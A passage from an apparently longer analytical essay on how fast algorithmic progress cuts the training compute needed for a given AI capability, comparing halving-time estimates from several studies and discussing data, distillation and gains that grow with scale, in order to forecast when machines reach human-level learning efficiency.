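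Each effective quantity has its own doubling time, which is T_N = ln 2/n for parameters and T_D = ln 2/d for data. Training compute is about 6 × N × D, so doubling either effective quantity doubles effective compute. The growth rates therefore add, and the doubling time for effective compute, T_C, follows from

1/T_C = 1/T_N + 1/T_D

If effective parameters doubled every 24 months and effective data every 12, effective compute would double every eight months. The compute needed to reach a fixed loss would therefore halve every eight months, so T_C is the H in the forecasting formula.

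In the fit's central estimates, nearly all of the gain came from effective data, which doubled about every six and a half months, while effective parameters did not grow at all. But this division is unreliable. When Ho and colleagues refitted the formula to resampled data, a higher rate for parameters tended to come with a lower rate for data, and they could not establish either rate with confidence. The sum of the two rates was more reliable, and was positive in about 95 per cent of the resamples. The fit also cannot separate algorithms that make better use of text from text that is itself better. The gain in effective data is therefore weak evidence that machines are approaching human data efficiency.

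Ho and colleagues' preferred version of the formula gave a median halving time of 6.1 months, with a 90 per cent interval from 3.3 to 11.3. They also tried other versions, such as ones with separate exponents for each collection of test text or exponents that changed over time. Many fitted the data about as well but gave different rates, so they pooled the estimates. The pooled median was 7.5 months, with a 90 per cent interval from 1.7 to 22.5, published as "approximately every 8 months" and "around 2 to 22 months". Their preprint had given an interval of 5 to 14 months. They later corrected errors in the data and pooled a wider range of versions, which widened the interval.

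A halving every 7.5 months from 2014 to 2023 compounds to a gain of about 22,000-fold. Ho and colleagues never saw a saving of even 10,000-fold between two models in their data. They warn against assuming that today's methods would let a tiny model match a much larger old one, partly because some gains depend on the size of the training run. The middle 80 per cent of their models trained with between 3.6 × 10^17 and 1.1 × 10^22 FLOP. The top of that range is about a hundredth of a human lifetime budget, so the rate comes almost entirely from runs far smaller than the ones the argument is about.

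Progress was also uneven. Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer alone was equivalent to a 9.6-fold increase in compute, or more than three halvings, although the interval runs from 4.3 to 34.5. To test whether the overall rate had changed, they compared the years before and after various dates. Progress was markedly faster after the start of 2017 than before it, but other dividing dates showed little difference, and they did not find strong evidence of a sharp acceleration.

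### How each method can mislead

A fixed threshold measures an observed saving, which another team can check by training the same networks. But the result applies only to the chosen level of performance. VGG-11, which is more accurate than AlexNet when fully trained, needed about 40 per cent more compute than AlexNet to reach the same score. By this measure it was a step backwards, although it was useful to anyone who wanted higher accuracy. The saving also depends on the size of the network. When Hernandez and Brown shrank ResNet-50 to suit the lower target, it reached that target with 2.1 times less compute.

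The method also depends on people continuing to train models to old standards, and few do. Ho and colleagues applied it to their own data by looking for later models that matched two earlier ones, Megatron-LM and ALiBi, with less compute. This gave halving times of 11.7 and 16.6 months, both implying slower progress than their fitted rate. In their preprint, the same exercise with three reference models had given halving times from 5.9 to 14.9 months.

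Fitting a formula avoids the choice of a single level and uses far more data, but it requires stronger assumptions. Ho and colleagues' main version assumes that the rate of progress is constant and that older recurrent networks and transformers follow the same scaling law. The halving time is also a ratio of two small fitted numbers. For data, it is β × ln 2 divided by the yearly fall in the data term, estimated at 0.038. Varying β alone across its 90 per cent interval, 0.020 to 0.050, changes the halving time from about four months to eleven. When loss responds only weakly to extra data, a small yearly improvement in loss translates into a large estimated saving in data.

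The estimated halving time also depends on how training data is counted. Ho and colleagues used the size of the dataset, although some models train on the same text many times. When they counted every token processed, including repeats, the median halving time fell to 3.0 months. When they also assumed a single pass for models whose number of passes they did not know, it fell to 1.7 months. They doubted these figures because repeated passes bring diminishing returns, and adjusting for this raised the medians to 3.4 and 5.8 months.

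Inconsistent tests can also distort the estimates. By this method, a year of algorithmic progress lowers perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token, by about 10 per cent. In an experiment by another team, adding Wikipedia and other high-quality text to a training set of fixed size lowered perplexity on WikiText from 8.27 to 5.59. That drop is equivalent to between three and four years of progress, but much of it may reflect how closely the training text resembled the test. Ho and colleagues checked for this problem by refitting their formula to only the roughly 85 per cent of models that trained on the training portion of the test collections. They found a halving time of 5.7 months, so the problem does not seem to have driven their result.

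A harder problem is that algorithms improved as training runs grew. If the teams with the best algorithms also trained the largest models, the fitted effect of compute includes some of the gains from algorithms, and the estimate of H is too long. If teams with little compute worked hardest on efficiency, the estimate is too short. Published results alone cannot show which happened. Training old and new methods at the same scale would give better evidence.

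The halving times of nine months for images and eight for text could reflect similar mistakes, because both come from the same kind of fit and Erdil and Besiroglu worked on both studies. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between independent estimates would be. The 16-month halving time from AlexNet is longer but was measured more directly, and the threshold check on language models gave results closer to it.

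Uncertainty in H affects the forecast more than uncertainty in the brain's computing rate does. As H varies from 2 to 22 months, the time needed to close Davidson and Houlden's gap varies from about 2 to 24 years, whereas varying the brain's rate gave a range of 4.4 to 13.3 years.

None of the three studies measured the abilities that matter most for forecasting human-level machines. Ho told MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, that the team's approach "doesn't measure algorithmic progress on downstream tasks like coding and math problems". Researchers have since tried to cover more of what models can do. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) fits a model of general capability and checks it by looking for newer systems that match older ones with less compute. Some later estimates of the halving time are close to eight months, including the six months and seven and a half months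 that *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists beside the eight-month estimate, and others are much shorter.

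## Estimates of efficiency gains since 2023 and why they disagree

Pretraining loss has become a poorer guide to what a model can do, because developers now improve their models a great deal after pretraining. Researchers who measure progress since 2023 have mostly switched to benchmark scores, which reflect both stages of training. Their central estimates of the yearly fall in required compute range from about 3.5-fold to 60-fold, equivalent to halving times of nearly seven months and two months.

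### Four estimates

A single benchmark is of little use over several years, because early models score close to zero on it and later ones close to 100 per cent. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, researchers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind got round this by placing 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. A model scores about 50 per cent on a benchmark whose difficulty equals its capability, more on easier benchmarks and less on harder ones. The researchers then related capability to training compute:

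capability = k × ln(compute) + b

Here k is the effect of extra compute, and b rises as algorithms and data improve. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for the same capability falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k).

They used three generations of Meta's Llama models to isolate k. Models of one generation share a training recipe and differ mainly in size, so differences in their capability should come from compute. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models of their day, excluding those the researchers treated as distilled, b rose by 0.297 a year. The required compute therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

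This estimate depends heavily on k, which comes from only 12 models. Using only the Llama 2 models gives a fourfold yearly fall, using only the Llama 3.1 models gives a twentyfold one, and the full range runs from no improvement to a 50-fold fall. Following the models with the best algorithms for their date, instead of the most capable ones, gave a ninefold fall.

MIRI used a more direct method for its estimate of 16× to 60× a year:

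1. Take the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, and set a threshold at every fifth point.
2. For each threshold, list the models that reached it with less training compute than any model before them.
3. Fit a line to show how fast the compute fell.

The rates for individual thresholds ranged from 2× to about 30,000× a year. The median was 16×, and an average weighted towards the better-documented thresholds was 57×, which MIRI rounds to 60×. Overall, MIRI expected a 20-fold fall over the following year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2× to 200×.

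The 30,000-fold rate shows how the method can go wrong. xAI's Grok 3 was the first model in the data to score 45, and about a week later Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the same threshold with far less compute, but algorithms had not become ten times better in that week. Epoch AI gives a similar example. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and matched it with a fifth of the compute, which would be a gain of 5^12, or about 240 million times, per year.

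One critic objected that wasteful models drove the whole result. Many researchers believe that Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B used enormous amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so any ordinary successor would look like a breakthrough. When MIRI's analyst reran the calculation without these two models, the weighted average fell from 57× to 44× and the median stayed at 16×, and the critic accepted that the claim was wrong. The critic still thought the method exaggerated progress, for reasons related more to benchmarks than to outliers. But the critic's own forecast for the next year was a 13-fold fall, not far from MIRI's 20-fold.

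The third estimate looks much lower. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, studied 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They used one benchmark, MMLU-Pro, a hard test of knowledge and reasoning, and fitted

ln(score / (1 − score)) = constant + β × log(compute) + period + developer + remainder

The period term captures progress that all developers share, and the developer term captures one company's lasting advantage, its "secret sauce". The remainder is specific to a single model. Tenfold more compute raises the left-hand side by 0.79, enough to raise a score of 50 per cent to about 69 per cent.

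Shared progress over the whole study was a factor of 7.5. The midpoints of the first and last periods, spring 2023 and late 2024, are about 19 or 20 months apart, so the rate is about 3.5× a year. That is a halving time of 6.7 months, close to the eight months that Ho and colleagues found for the years before 2023. Differences between developers were larger. DeepSeek used compute 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers did, and Microsoft about 60 times. Even within one company, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency used compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th.

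Anson Ho, lead author of both the 2024 language-model study and the Rosetta Stone paper, reviewed this literature for Epoch AI in February 2026. Ho's best guess is that the training compute needed to reach a given capability, including post-training, falls tenfold each year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2× to 50×. Ho warns that this guess might change from day to day.

| Estimate | Yardstick | Yearly fall in compute | Halving time |
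|---|---|---|---|
| Mertens and colleagues, shared progress only | MMLU-Pro | about 3.5× | 6.7 months |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 38 benchmarks on one scale | 6× (1× to 50×) | 4.6 months |
| Ho's review for Epoch AI | judgement from all the evidence | 10× (2× to 50×) | 3.6 months |
| MIRI | average of ten benchmarks | 16× to 60× | 2.9 to 2 months |

These are not four independent measurements. Ho worked on two of them, and MIRI took its compute figures from Epoch AI's database.

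### Why the numbers differ

Estimates differ partly because they measure different things, as the data of Mertens and colleagues show. Shared progress gives 3.5× a year. They also measured the least compute a model needed to reach a low score, 15 per cent after adjusting for guessing, which a model first passed in January 2023. By the end of the study in March 2025, that compute had fallen 50-fold among major developers and 8,000-fold with small developers included, or about 6× and 60× a year. A single collection of models can therefore yield rates as far apart as the highest and lowest estimates in the table.

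The 60-fold figure describes the best result at each date, which one exceptional model can set. It is a catch-up rate, meaning how quickly somebody else can match a leading developer's result with less compute. The 3.5-fold figure describes the typical developer. Neither is quite the rate at which the leading developers' own methods improve, which determines how much compute the first human-level machine will take. The catch-up rate would become relevant only after such a machine exists.

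Post-training can greatly improve a model's abilities without changing its pretraining loss. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 had nearly identical pretraining losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capability. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its reasoning model o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. Measuring only loss would show no progress in either case. Ho's review puts the gain from early reasoning models at roughly tenfold on some science and mathematics tests, so estimates based on benchmarks tend to show faster progress than those based on loss.

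Benchmark studies can overstate efficiency gains because their scores include the benefits of post-training, while their compute figures usually exclude it. MIRI's analysis assumes that post-training took less than a tenth as much compute as pretraining for the vast majority of the models it covers, which would make the error small. The error grows as developers devote a larger share of compute to post-training. A model that used as much compute after pretraining as during it would look twice as efficient as it is.

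Reasoning models also use more compute when they run, which offsets some of the saving in training. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B took about 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Its Qwen3-30B-A3B did better 7.5 months later with 7.8 × 10^23, an elevenfold saving that is close to the 60× trend. But the newer model wrote about 60 million tokens to complete the index's tests, seven times as many as the older one.

**Tuning to the test.** Later models are more likely to have trained on material that resembles the benchmark, or on the questions themselves. When Mertens and colleagues repeated their analysis on a set of hard mathematics problems, they found shared progress of 11-fold instead of 7.5-fold, and a spread between a company's models of 186-fold instead of 41-fold. They suggest that some developers had targeted mathematics. Ho treats possible tuning as a reason to lower the estimate only slightly, because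 models apply some of what they learn to other work.

Most leading developers do not publish their training compute, so outsiders either infer it or leave the model out of their analysis. MIRI used only models with reasonably reliable compute figures, which excluded many of the best proprietary ones. If outsiders overestimate the compute used to train recent models, they underestimate algorithmic progress.

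The 2024 study fits its data as if all developers were equally skilled at a given date. Whitfill (2025), *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that this biases the estimate if developers choose how much compute to use based on the quality of their algorithms, which the data do not record.

Suppose one company's methods are ten times as efficient as a rival's, and its success brings in enough money to train with ten times the compute. Its models will perform as well as the rival's would with a hundred times the compute. A fit that ignores this difference in efficiency attributes the whole improvement to the tenfold difference in compute, and so doubles the estimated gain from each tenfold increase in compute. A year of algorithmic progress equivalent to ten times the compute will then look equivalent to about three times the compute, the square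 root of ten.

Ho accepts the point and says the true growth rate might be up to nine times slower than the 2024 study found, which would stretch an eight-month halving time to six years. Mertens and colleagues partly correct for this with developer terms, which absorb any lasting difference in skill, and they still find a halving time of about 6.7 months. The ninefold correction therefore looks unlikely for the years they cover, but it remains possible because a company's skill can change from year to year and its models can differ 41-fold from one another.

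### How much of the gain is better data

Ho finds a tenfold yearly gain hard to explain by new algorithms alone. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so that rate would imply a millionfold improvement between two designs that are not very different. One explanation is that some gains grow with the size of the training run, as with the change from recurrent networks to the transformer. Another is that some of the improvement comes from data.

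Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argues that most of what people call algorithmic progress is progress in data. Early language models trained on raw web text. Developers now filter and rewrite their training text, mix it carefully, and add model-written text aimed at the tasks they care about. OpenAI and Anthropic also spend billions on data, and by Epoch AI's account Surge AI, which sells human-made training data, had over a billion dollars in revenue in the year to August 2025. Millidge cites Microsoft's small Phi models, trained largely on synthetic text, as an example of how far this can go. The Phi models may also help explain Microsoft's 60-fold advantage in the regression, since its developer term includes the effects of good data and teacher models.

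The spending is good evidence that data make models better, but it gives little indication of how many FLOP they save. Ho also has a reservation, because some studies that try to exclude distilled models and those trained on synthetic text still find fast progress.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, divides the gains into five kinds in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*:

1. Improvements to the learning algorithm itself, such as the network's design and the rule for adjusting weights. Byrnes puts these at less than tenfold in total since 2018, beyond the transformer and the right settings for it. The largest is probably the mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the network for each token, at two- to threefold.
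2. Methods that let a model take in much longer texts at once. Byrnes thinks they matter a great deal but can't put a number on them.
3. Optimisations for particular hardware. These make chips work closer to their full speed, which saves money and time, but the number of FLOP stays the same. They also have a ceiling, because no chip can be more than fully used.
4. Better data, including work by paid experts and distillation from stronger models.
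5. Changes that add new abilities, such as training models to reason at length or to handle images. Byrnes does not count these as efficiency.

Excluding reasoning training is debatable. If it lets a small model match a much larger one trained without it, then its gain is large and can be measured in equivalent compute, like that of any other improvement.

The first kind of estimate gives a tenfold gain since 2018, or about 30 per cent a year, which is the rate Cotra assumed in 2020. The learning algorithm may have improved about that slowly, with most of the remaining gains coming from data and post-training.

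Byrnes checks the breakdown against nanochat, a small language model by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that matches GPT-2 on a set of knowledge and reasoning tasks. Karpathy estimates that GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, using 32 chips for a week at $8 an hour each. Nanochat cost $73 to train, using a machine with eight graphics chips for three hours. The cost fell 600-fold in seven years, halving every nine months, which at first sight confirms the usual rate.

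The fall is in dollars, however. Byrnes suggests that it might divide as follows:

6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (learning algorithms) × 2.5 (optimisations) × 8 (better data) = 600

Only the learning algorithms and the data reduce the FLOP needed, together by a factor of 40. Over seven years, that is one halving every 16 months, which is half as fast as the headline rate and the same as Hernandez and Brown found for AlexNet. Learning algorithms alone would give a halving every three years. The split is a rough guess by Byrnes, who has never trained a language model, so these figures illustrate how much the definition matters. GPT-2 is also a low target, and the check doesn't measure the abilities that post-training has added since.

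### Learning from a stronger model

Developers can improve training data by filtering out junk and choosing good textbooks, as schools also do. They can also use distillation, which passes on what another model has already learned using more compute. These two methods have different implications for the comparison with a person.

A strong model can write millions of worked solutions to the kinds of problems a smaller model gets wrong. It can also supply its probability for every possible next word, whereas ordinary text shows only the word the writer chose. The smaller model no longer has to discover the patterns in human writing on its own, so its low training compute is the amount needed to copy an existing ability.

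People learn from teachers too, but each of those teachers acquired their knowledge within a single lifetime of about 10^24 FLOP, with help from earlier teachers who had the same limit. A distilled model's teacher may have used a hundred times that budget. If the student then trains on 10^24 FLOP, it shows that a machine can be taught an ability within a human budget by a teacher that far exceeded it. Whether any machine can reach the ability on that budget by learning from what people have written is an open question.

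Distilled models are still some evidence, because they show that a small network can hold an ability that it took a larger one to find. That rules out one reason the compute requirement might stay high. But halving times that include distillation are too optimistic to support the premise that machines will learn as efficiently as people do. The fastest estimates, which measure how quickly later models match earlier ones, probably include the most distillation.

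### Compute and algorithms at the frontier

Efficiency gains may explain little of the progress in the very best models. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90 per cent of frontier performance to compute. They estimate that training compute rose nearly 5,000-fold between Llama 2 70B, the best model in their first period, and GPT-4.5, the best in their last. On their calculation, that increase alone could account for the entire rise in the top score.

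Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, says nearly the opposite in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10^26 FLOP. Kaplan adds that public estimates of their training compute have typically been too high.

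The two accounts conflict most sharply over GPT-4.5. Llama 2 70B has 70 billion parameters and trained on two trillion tokens, so at six FLOP per parameter per token, its training took about 8 × 10^23 FLOP. Multiplying by 5,000 puts GPT-4.5 at around 4 × 10^27 FLOP. Algorithms look more important whether that estimate is right or too high. If it is right, Anthropic has since beaten GPT-4.5 with less than a fortieth of the compute, a large efficiency gain in about a year. If it is too high, as Kaplan's remark about outside estimates might suggest, the regression overstates the contribution of compute.

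Other differences reduce the conflict. The regression stops in March 2025, before most of the growth in post-training, and relies on one test that rewards knowledge heavily. According to the same regression, GPT-4.5 was also unusually inefficient by OpenAI's standards, so using it to represent the frontier favours compute as the explanation for progress. The figures in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* fall between the two positions. The best models gained about 0.55 units of capability a year, and better algorithms and data would have given about 0.3 of that with compute held fixed.

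Kaplan's statement is one company's account of its own models, and because it covers only "most" of them, the largest may have used more compute. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) relays a clarification from Twitter that the total includes post-training. In a reply there, Vladimir Nesov, who writes about the scale of training runs, considers Kaplan's figure consistent with Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, having passed 10^26 FLOP. Nesov also guesses that one of the smaller models learned partly from Mythos. If so, its total leaves out some of the compute behind its abilities, as DistilBERT's did.

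Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, which is compatible with the rest, since researchers need it to test new methods. The compute ceiling is useful for the comparison with people because a run of 10^26 FLOP is about a hundred human lifetimes at Carlsmith's central figure. Several of the best models of 2026 therefore trained within two orders of magnitude of B, not counting the compute used to train any models that may have taught them.

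## Gains that grow with the size of the training run

Researchers measured algorithmic progress over years when developers were also enlarging their training runs, by about 4.2 times a year for the leading models. The usual estimates assume that a better method saves the same share of compute in a small run as in a large one. Some methods do, but the most valuable ones seem to save a larger share as runs grow. If so, part of the measured rate results from the growth in training runs. The comparison with a human lifetime concerns what a machine can learn with a fixed amount of compute, about 10^24 FLOP.

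### Two lines on a plot

Imagine a plot with training compute along the bottom and pretraining loss up the side, both on logarithmic scales, so that equal distances stand for equal multiples. Gundlach and colleagues subtract 1.9 from every loss, which is their estimate of the error that no amount of training removes. The results for one method then lie close to a straight line that slopes downward:

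L − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

C is the training compute, A sets the height of the line and α sets its steepness. Ten times as much compute removes 19 per cent of the remaining loss when α is 0.093, and 14 per cent when α is 0.067.

A better method has a lower line. The horizontal distance between the old and new lines is the compute-equivalent gain. If the lines are parallel, the gain is constant, and the new method needs, say, a third of the compute at every level of loss. If the new line is steeper, the gain grows with the size of the run.

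To write the gain as a function f(C), set the loss of the old method with compute C equal to the loss of the new method with C/f(C):

A_old × C^(−α_old) = A_new × (C/f(C))^(−α_new)

Solving for f(C) gives

f(C) = (A_old/A_new)^(1/α_new) × C^(1 − α_old/α_new)

When the two lines are equally steep, the exponent on C is zero and the gain is constant. Experiments by Gundlach and colleagues found a steepness of 0.067 for the LSTM (long short-term memory network) and 0.093 for a modern transformer. The LSTM, the standard design for language before 2017, reads text one token at a time and carries forward a running summary, while a transformer can refer directly to any earlier token. The exponent is therefore 1 − 0.067/0.093, or 0.28, so each tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute multiplies the transformer's advantage by 10^0.28, about 1.9.

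### Small refinements and one large change

Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out which inventions could account for the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues had estimated for the decade to 2023. In each ablation, they swapped one component of a modern transformer for its older equivalent and measured how much more compute the altered model needed to reach the same loss. The model had only 3.6 million parameters, and the target loss of 5.3 was easy to reach.

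Most refinements helped only a little. A newer way of encoding each token's position saved a factor of 1.44, and a newer activation function, the formula each artificial neuron applies to its input, saved 1.17. The choice of learning-rate schedule made a difference of less than 5 per cent. The largest gains were 1.87, from moving the step that rescales the network's internal signals, and 1.67, from a better rule for adjusting the weights.

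These gains also overlap. When the team reverted four components at once to build a "retro" transformer like the 2017 original, multiplying the separate gains predicted a 3.55-fold difference, but the measured difference was 1.33-fold. From the LSTM to the modern transformer, the predicted difference was 21.7-fold and the measured difference was 7.9-fold. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The car might run worse than a Model T because its other parts do not suit the old engine, and a mechanic would then give the new engine too much credit. Using individual training curves instead of fitted lines changes the measured differences to 2.7-fold for the retro transformer and 5.9-fold for the LSTM, which are still smaller than the separate gains predict.

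*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that AI companies find many such multipliers of about 1.2, some of about 2 and a rare one of about 10. Because these gains overlap, multiplying them together would probably overstate the total.

The transformer's gains followed a different pattern from those of the refinements. Gundlach and colleagues trained networks of many sizes, including transformers of up to 29 million parameters, and compared the compute each design needed to reach the same loss. The paper first appeared in November 2025, and a revision in November 2026 changed many of its numbers, so commentary written between the two versions uses the old ones.

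| Transformer's gain over the LSTM | First version | Latest version |
|---|---|---|
| At a loss of 5.3 | 6.3× | 7.9× |
| At a loss of 4.4, which is harder to reach | 26× | 29× |
| At the compute of 2017, by extrapolation | 91× | 77× |

The retro and modern transformers, by contrast, had nearly the same steepness, 0.089 and 0.093. The refinements since 2017 lowered the line slightly but hardly changed its steepness.

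The comparison is fair only if the LSTM was tuned as well as the transformer. The team tuned the learning rate separately for each design and switched off dropout, which older recipes recommended to prevent overfitting. Removing dropout lowered the LSTM's loss from 6.5 to 5.9. A two-layer version did worse at every size. But researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers and very little time on scaling LSTMs, and Gundlach and colleagues accept that better settings might narrow the gap. Even the 29-fold figure may involve some extrapolation, because an LSTM on the fitted line needs nearly 10^18 FLOP to reach a loss of 4.4, and Epoch AI reports that the LSTM runs in the paper's first version stayed below 10^17.

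Josephson sorted advances in a similar way a few months earlier. In a test on a language model with 165 million parameters, three refinements together gave a 3.5-fold gain, compared with 10- to 50-fold for the transformer at large scale. That contrast is weaker evidence, because the transformer's figure came from the literature rather than from tests at several sizes. One of the three refinements, FlashAttention, also makes chips run faster without reducing the number of FLOP.

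### Dividing compute between parameters and text

The other large change needed no new network design. A developer with a fixed budget can train a big model on a little text or a smaller model on more text. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues published a rule that used most of any extra compute to add parameters. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that parameters and text should grow at about the same pace, and trained a model called Chinchilla to show it.

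Gundlach and colleagues work out the cost of the mistake by treating Hoffmann's formula for loss as the truth:

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

They insert the number of parameters, N, and of training tokens, D, that each rule would choose for a budget C, then calculate how much less compute the Chinchilla rule needs to match the loss under the Kaplan rule. For a budget of 10^24 FLOP, the Kaplan rule gives about 1.2 trillion parameters and 140 billion tokens. The Chinchilla rule gives about 41 billion parameters and 4 trillion tokens. Their formula for the gain then yields these values:

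| Budget under the Kaplan rule (FLOP) | Gain from switching to the Chinchilla rule |
|---|---|
| 10^19 | 1.0× |
| 10^20 | 1.2× |
| 10^22 | 3.4× |
| 10^23 | 7.3× |
| 10^24 | 18× |

Kaplan's team had fitted its rule to small models, where the two rules nearly agree. The correction would not have helped a developer training a model with 10^19 FLOP in 2020, but a developer using as much compute as a human brain uses in a lifetime could have saved more than 90% of it.

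The saving in compute came from training on more text, nearly 30 times as much at the same budget of 10^24 FLOP. At Cotra's estimate of reading speed, 4 trillion tokens would take more than a thousand lifetimes to read. This part of algorithmic progress therefore narrowed the gap between machines and people in compute but widened it in data.

### How much the two changes explain

To estimate the total gain, Gundlach and colleagues extended their lines to the compute of notable models in 2023 and added the ablations and some published estimates. In the latest version of the paper, the total is a 3,360-fold gain over the LSTM. Moving from the LSTM to a transformer scaled by the Kaplan rule accounts for 352-fold, and the Chinchilla correction for 3.7-fold. Together they multiply to about 1,300-fold, which is 10.3 of the total's 11.7 halvings, or 88 per cent. In the first version, the 2023 total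 was 6,930-fold and the share was 89 per cent.

Ho and colleagues' 22,000-fold gain is 14.4 halvings, so the reconstruction leaves a factor of about 6.5 unexplained. Better data could cover much of that. Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on data, but they cite a comparison in which one carefully built dataset was ten times as efficient as a baseline, while most common web datasets were within a factor of three of each other. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026) compares model recipes from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, an open model, with datasets published between 2019 and 2025. It finds that most of the progress came from data, but calls it naive to conclude that the work on models mattered much less.

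The totals are sensitive to the slopes. If the difference in slope between the LSTM and the transformer were a quarter larger or smaller, and the lines still matched the measurements at 10^16 FLOP, the total would be anywhere from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. The larger figure exceeds the estimate by Ho and colleagues. The share of the gain that comes from the two large changes is more certain than the total, because they made up most of the gain in every variant that Gundlach and colleagues tried.

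Epoch AI criticises how far the results are extrapolated. The experiments covered training runs of 10^13 to 10^18 FLOP, but the conclusions extend to about 10^23, five orders of magnitude further. The relationship between gains and scale might change over that range. The Kaplan rule also came from careful fits to small models, and it failed at large ones.

### Progress without new ideas

A steeper line also makes the measured rate of progress depend on the baseline. Suppose researchers settle on a modern transformer with a mixture of experts, invent nothing more, and only train larger models each year. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that this unchanging method's efficiency, measured against an LSTM, would grow by about 63 per cent a year, so the compute it needs relative to the LSTM would halve every 17 months. Its efficiency would not grow when measured against a dense transformer, which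 uses every parameter for every token, because they assume that a mixture of experts gives the same twofold gain at any size.

Both measurements are correct. An LSTM large enough to match each year's model would need a growing multiple of that model's compute, but the difference is not an actual saving, because nobody was going to train the LSTM. In the formula for the wait, C is the compute a human-level machine needs with present methods, so a forecaster needs the rate of improvement over present methods. Published halving times include some of this apparent growth, so they are too short for forecasting by an unknown amount.

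Even the dense transformer may be too old a reference. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* lists later work in which the advantage of a mixture of experts also grows with compute. *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025), a study of more than 300 trained models, found that the gain over a dense equivalent rises as a power of the compute budget. Its 17.5-billion-parameter model, designed using the fitted law, has more than a sevenfold gain. Forethought places that estimate at 10^22 FLOP and cites another of a 20-fold gain at only 10^20 FLOP. The two estimates differ widely, but in both the gain rises with the size of the run.

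The LessWrong discussion *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* suggests why older comparisons found only a twofold gain. One commenter cites results in which a network that uses an eighth of its experts at a time needs a third of the compute, and one that uses a thirty-second needs a sixth. These networks need three and six times as many tokens per parameter in use, respectively, so developers save compute by using more data, as with the Chinchilla correction. A test that gives both designs the same number of tokens per parameter would miss much of the difference.

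### What a fixed budget changes

Forethought uses figures from the first version of the paper to separate the effect of larger runs from the effect of better methods. With runs growing each year, as they did historically, methods improved 21,400-fold over the LSTM between 2017 and 2025, a halving time of about seven months. This is close to the estimate by Ho and colleagues. With compute fixed at 10^18 FLOP, the gain over the same period was only 155-fold, a halving time of about 13 months.

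Even that slower rate comes almost entirely from the transformer. The other gains at 10^18 FLOP are mainly a twofold gain from a mixture of experts and a 1.33-fold gain from later refinements, which together make about 1.4 halvings in eight years.

Both the seven-month and 13-month figures need adjusting before they go into the formula. A budget of 10^24 FLOP is a million times larger than one of 10^18, so steeper lines can produce larger gains there. But present methods include the transformer's advantage and the Chinchilla correction, so both are already counted in C.

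Researchers measured algorithmic progress while training runs were growing, so the gains from steeper lines grew too. Extrapolating to human learning involves the opposite, a training requirement that shrinks towards 10^24 FLOP. Davidson and Houlden assume that a suitable machine needs 10^28 FLOP today. If a new method saves a factor of 100 at that size, the requirement falls to 10^26. A second method, steeper than the first by the same proportion as the transformer is than the LSTM, might also have saved a factor of 100 at 10^28 FLOP, but at 10^26 it saves only 100/10^(0.28 × 2), or about 28. Together the two methods save about 2,800-fold instead of 10,000-fold, and the next method will save less again.

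Some gains shrink as the training run grows. Forethought cites research concluding that filtering the training text helps small runs but hurts very large ones, so that with enough compute it would be best not to filter at all. Such methods become more useful as the compute requirement falls, although few frontier developers would have a reason to look for them.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, give an extreme case of dependence on scale. Instead of making capability proportional to algorithmic quality A times training compute T, they suppose that

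capability = min(A, T) × T

Better algorithms raise capability only while A is smaller than T. Once A reaches T, capability stays at T² until compute grows. If the world worked like this, a budget of 10^24 FLOP would limit what a machine could learn, possibly to less than human ability. Nobody has shown that it does, but the model shows how badly a simple multiplication can mislead.

Another explanation Cunningham and colleagues offer is that researchers may have found methods that favour large runs because they were planning large runs. If budgets had been fixed, they would have looked for methods that make better use of small budgets, as university laboratories already do to some extent. The slow progress at 10^18 FLOP would then partly reflect a lack of interest in that scale, and a determined effort at a fixed budget could make faster progress.

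Their paper reports that the training time needed to reach GPT-2's pretraining loss fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, which fits this view. That is a halving about every nine months at a low, fixed level of performance. As with nanochat's cost, part of the fall probably comes from fuller use of chips, so the saving in FLOP was smaller. Still, hobbyists and researchers have competed to match GPT-2 cheaply, and their progress suggests that requirements at a modest scale can fall quickly when people work on them.

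### Evidence near 10^24 FLOP

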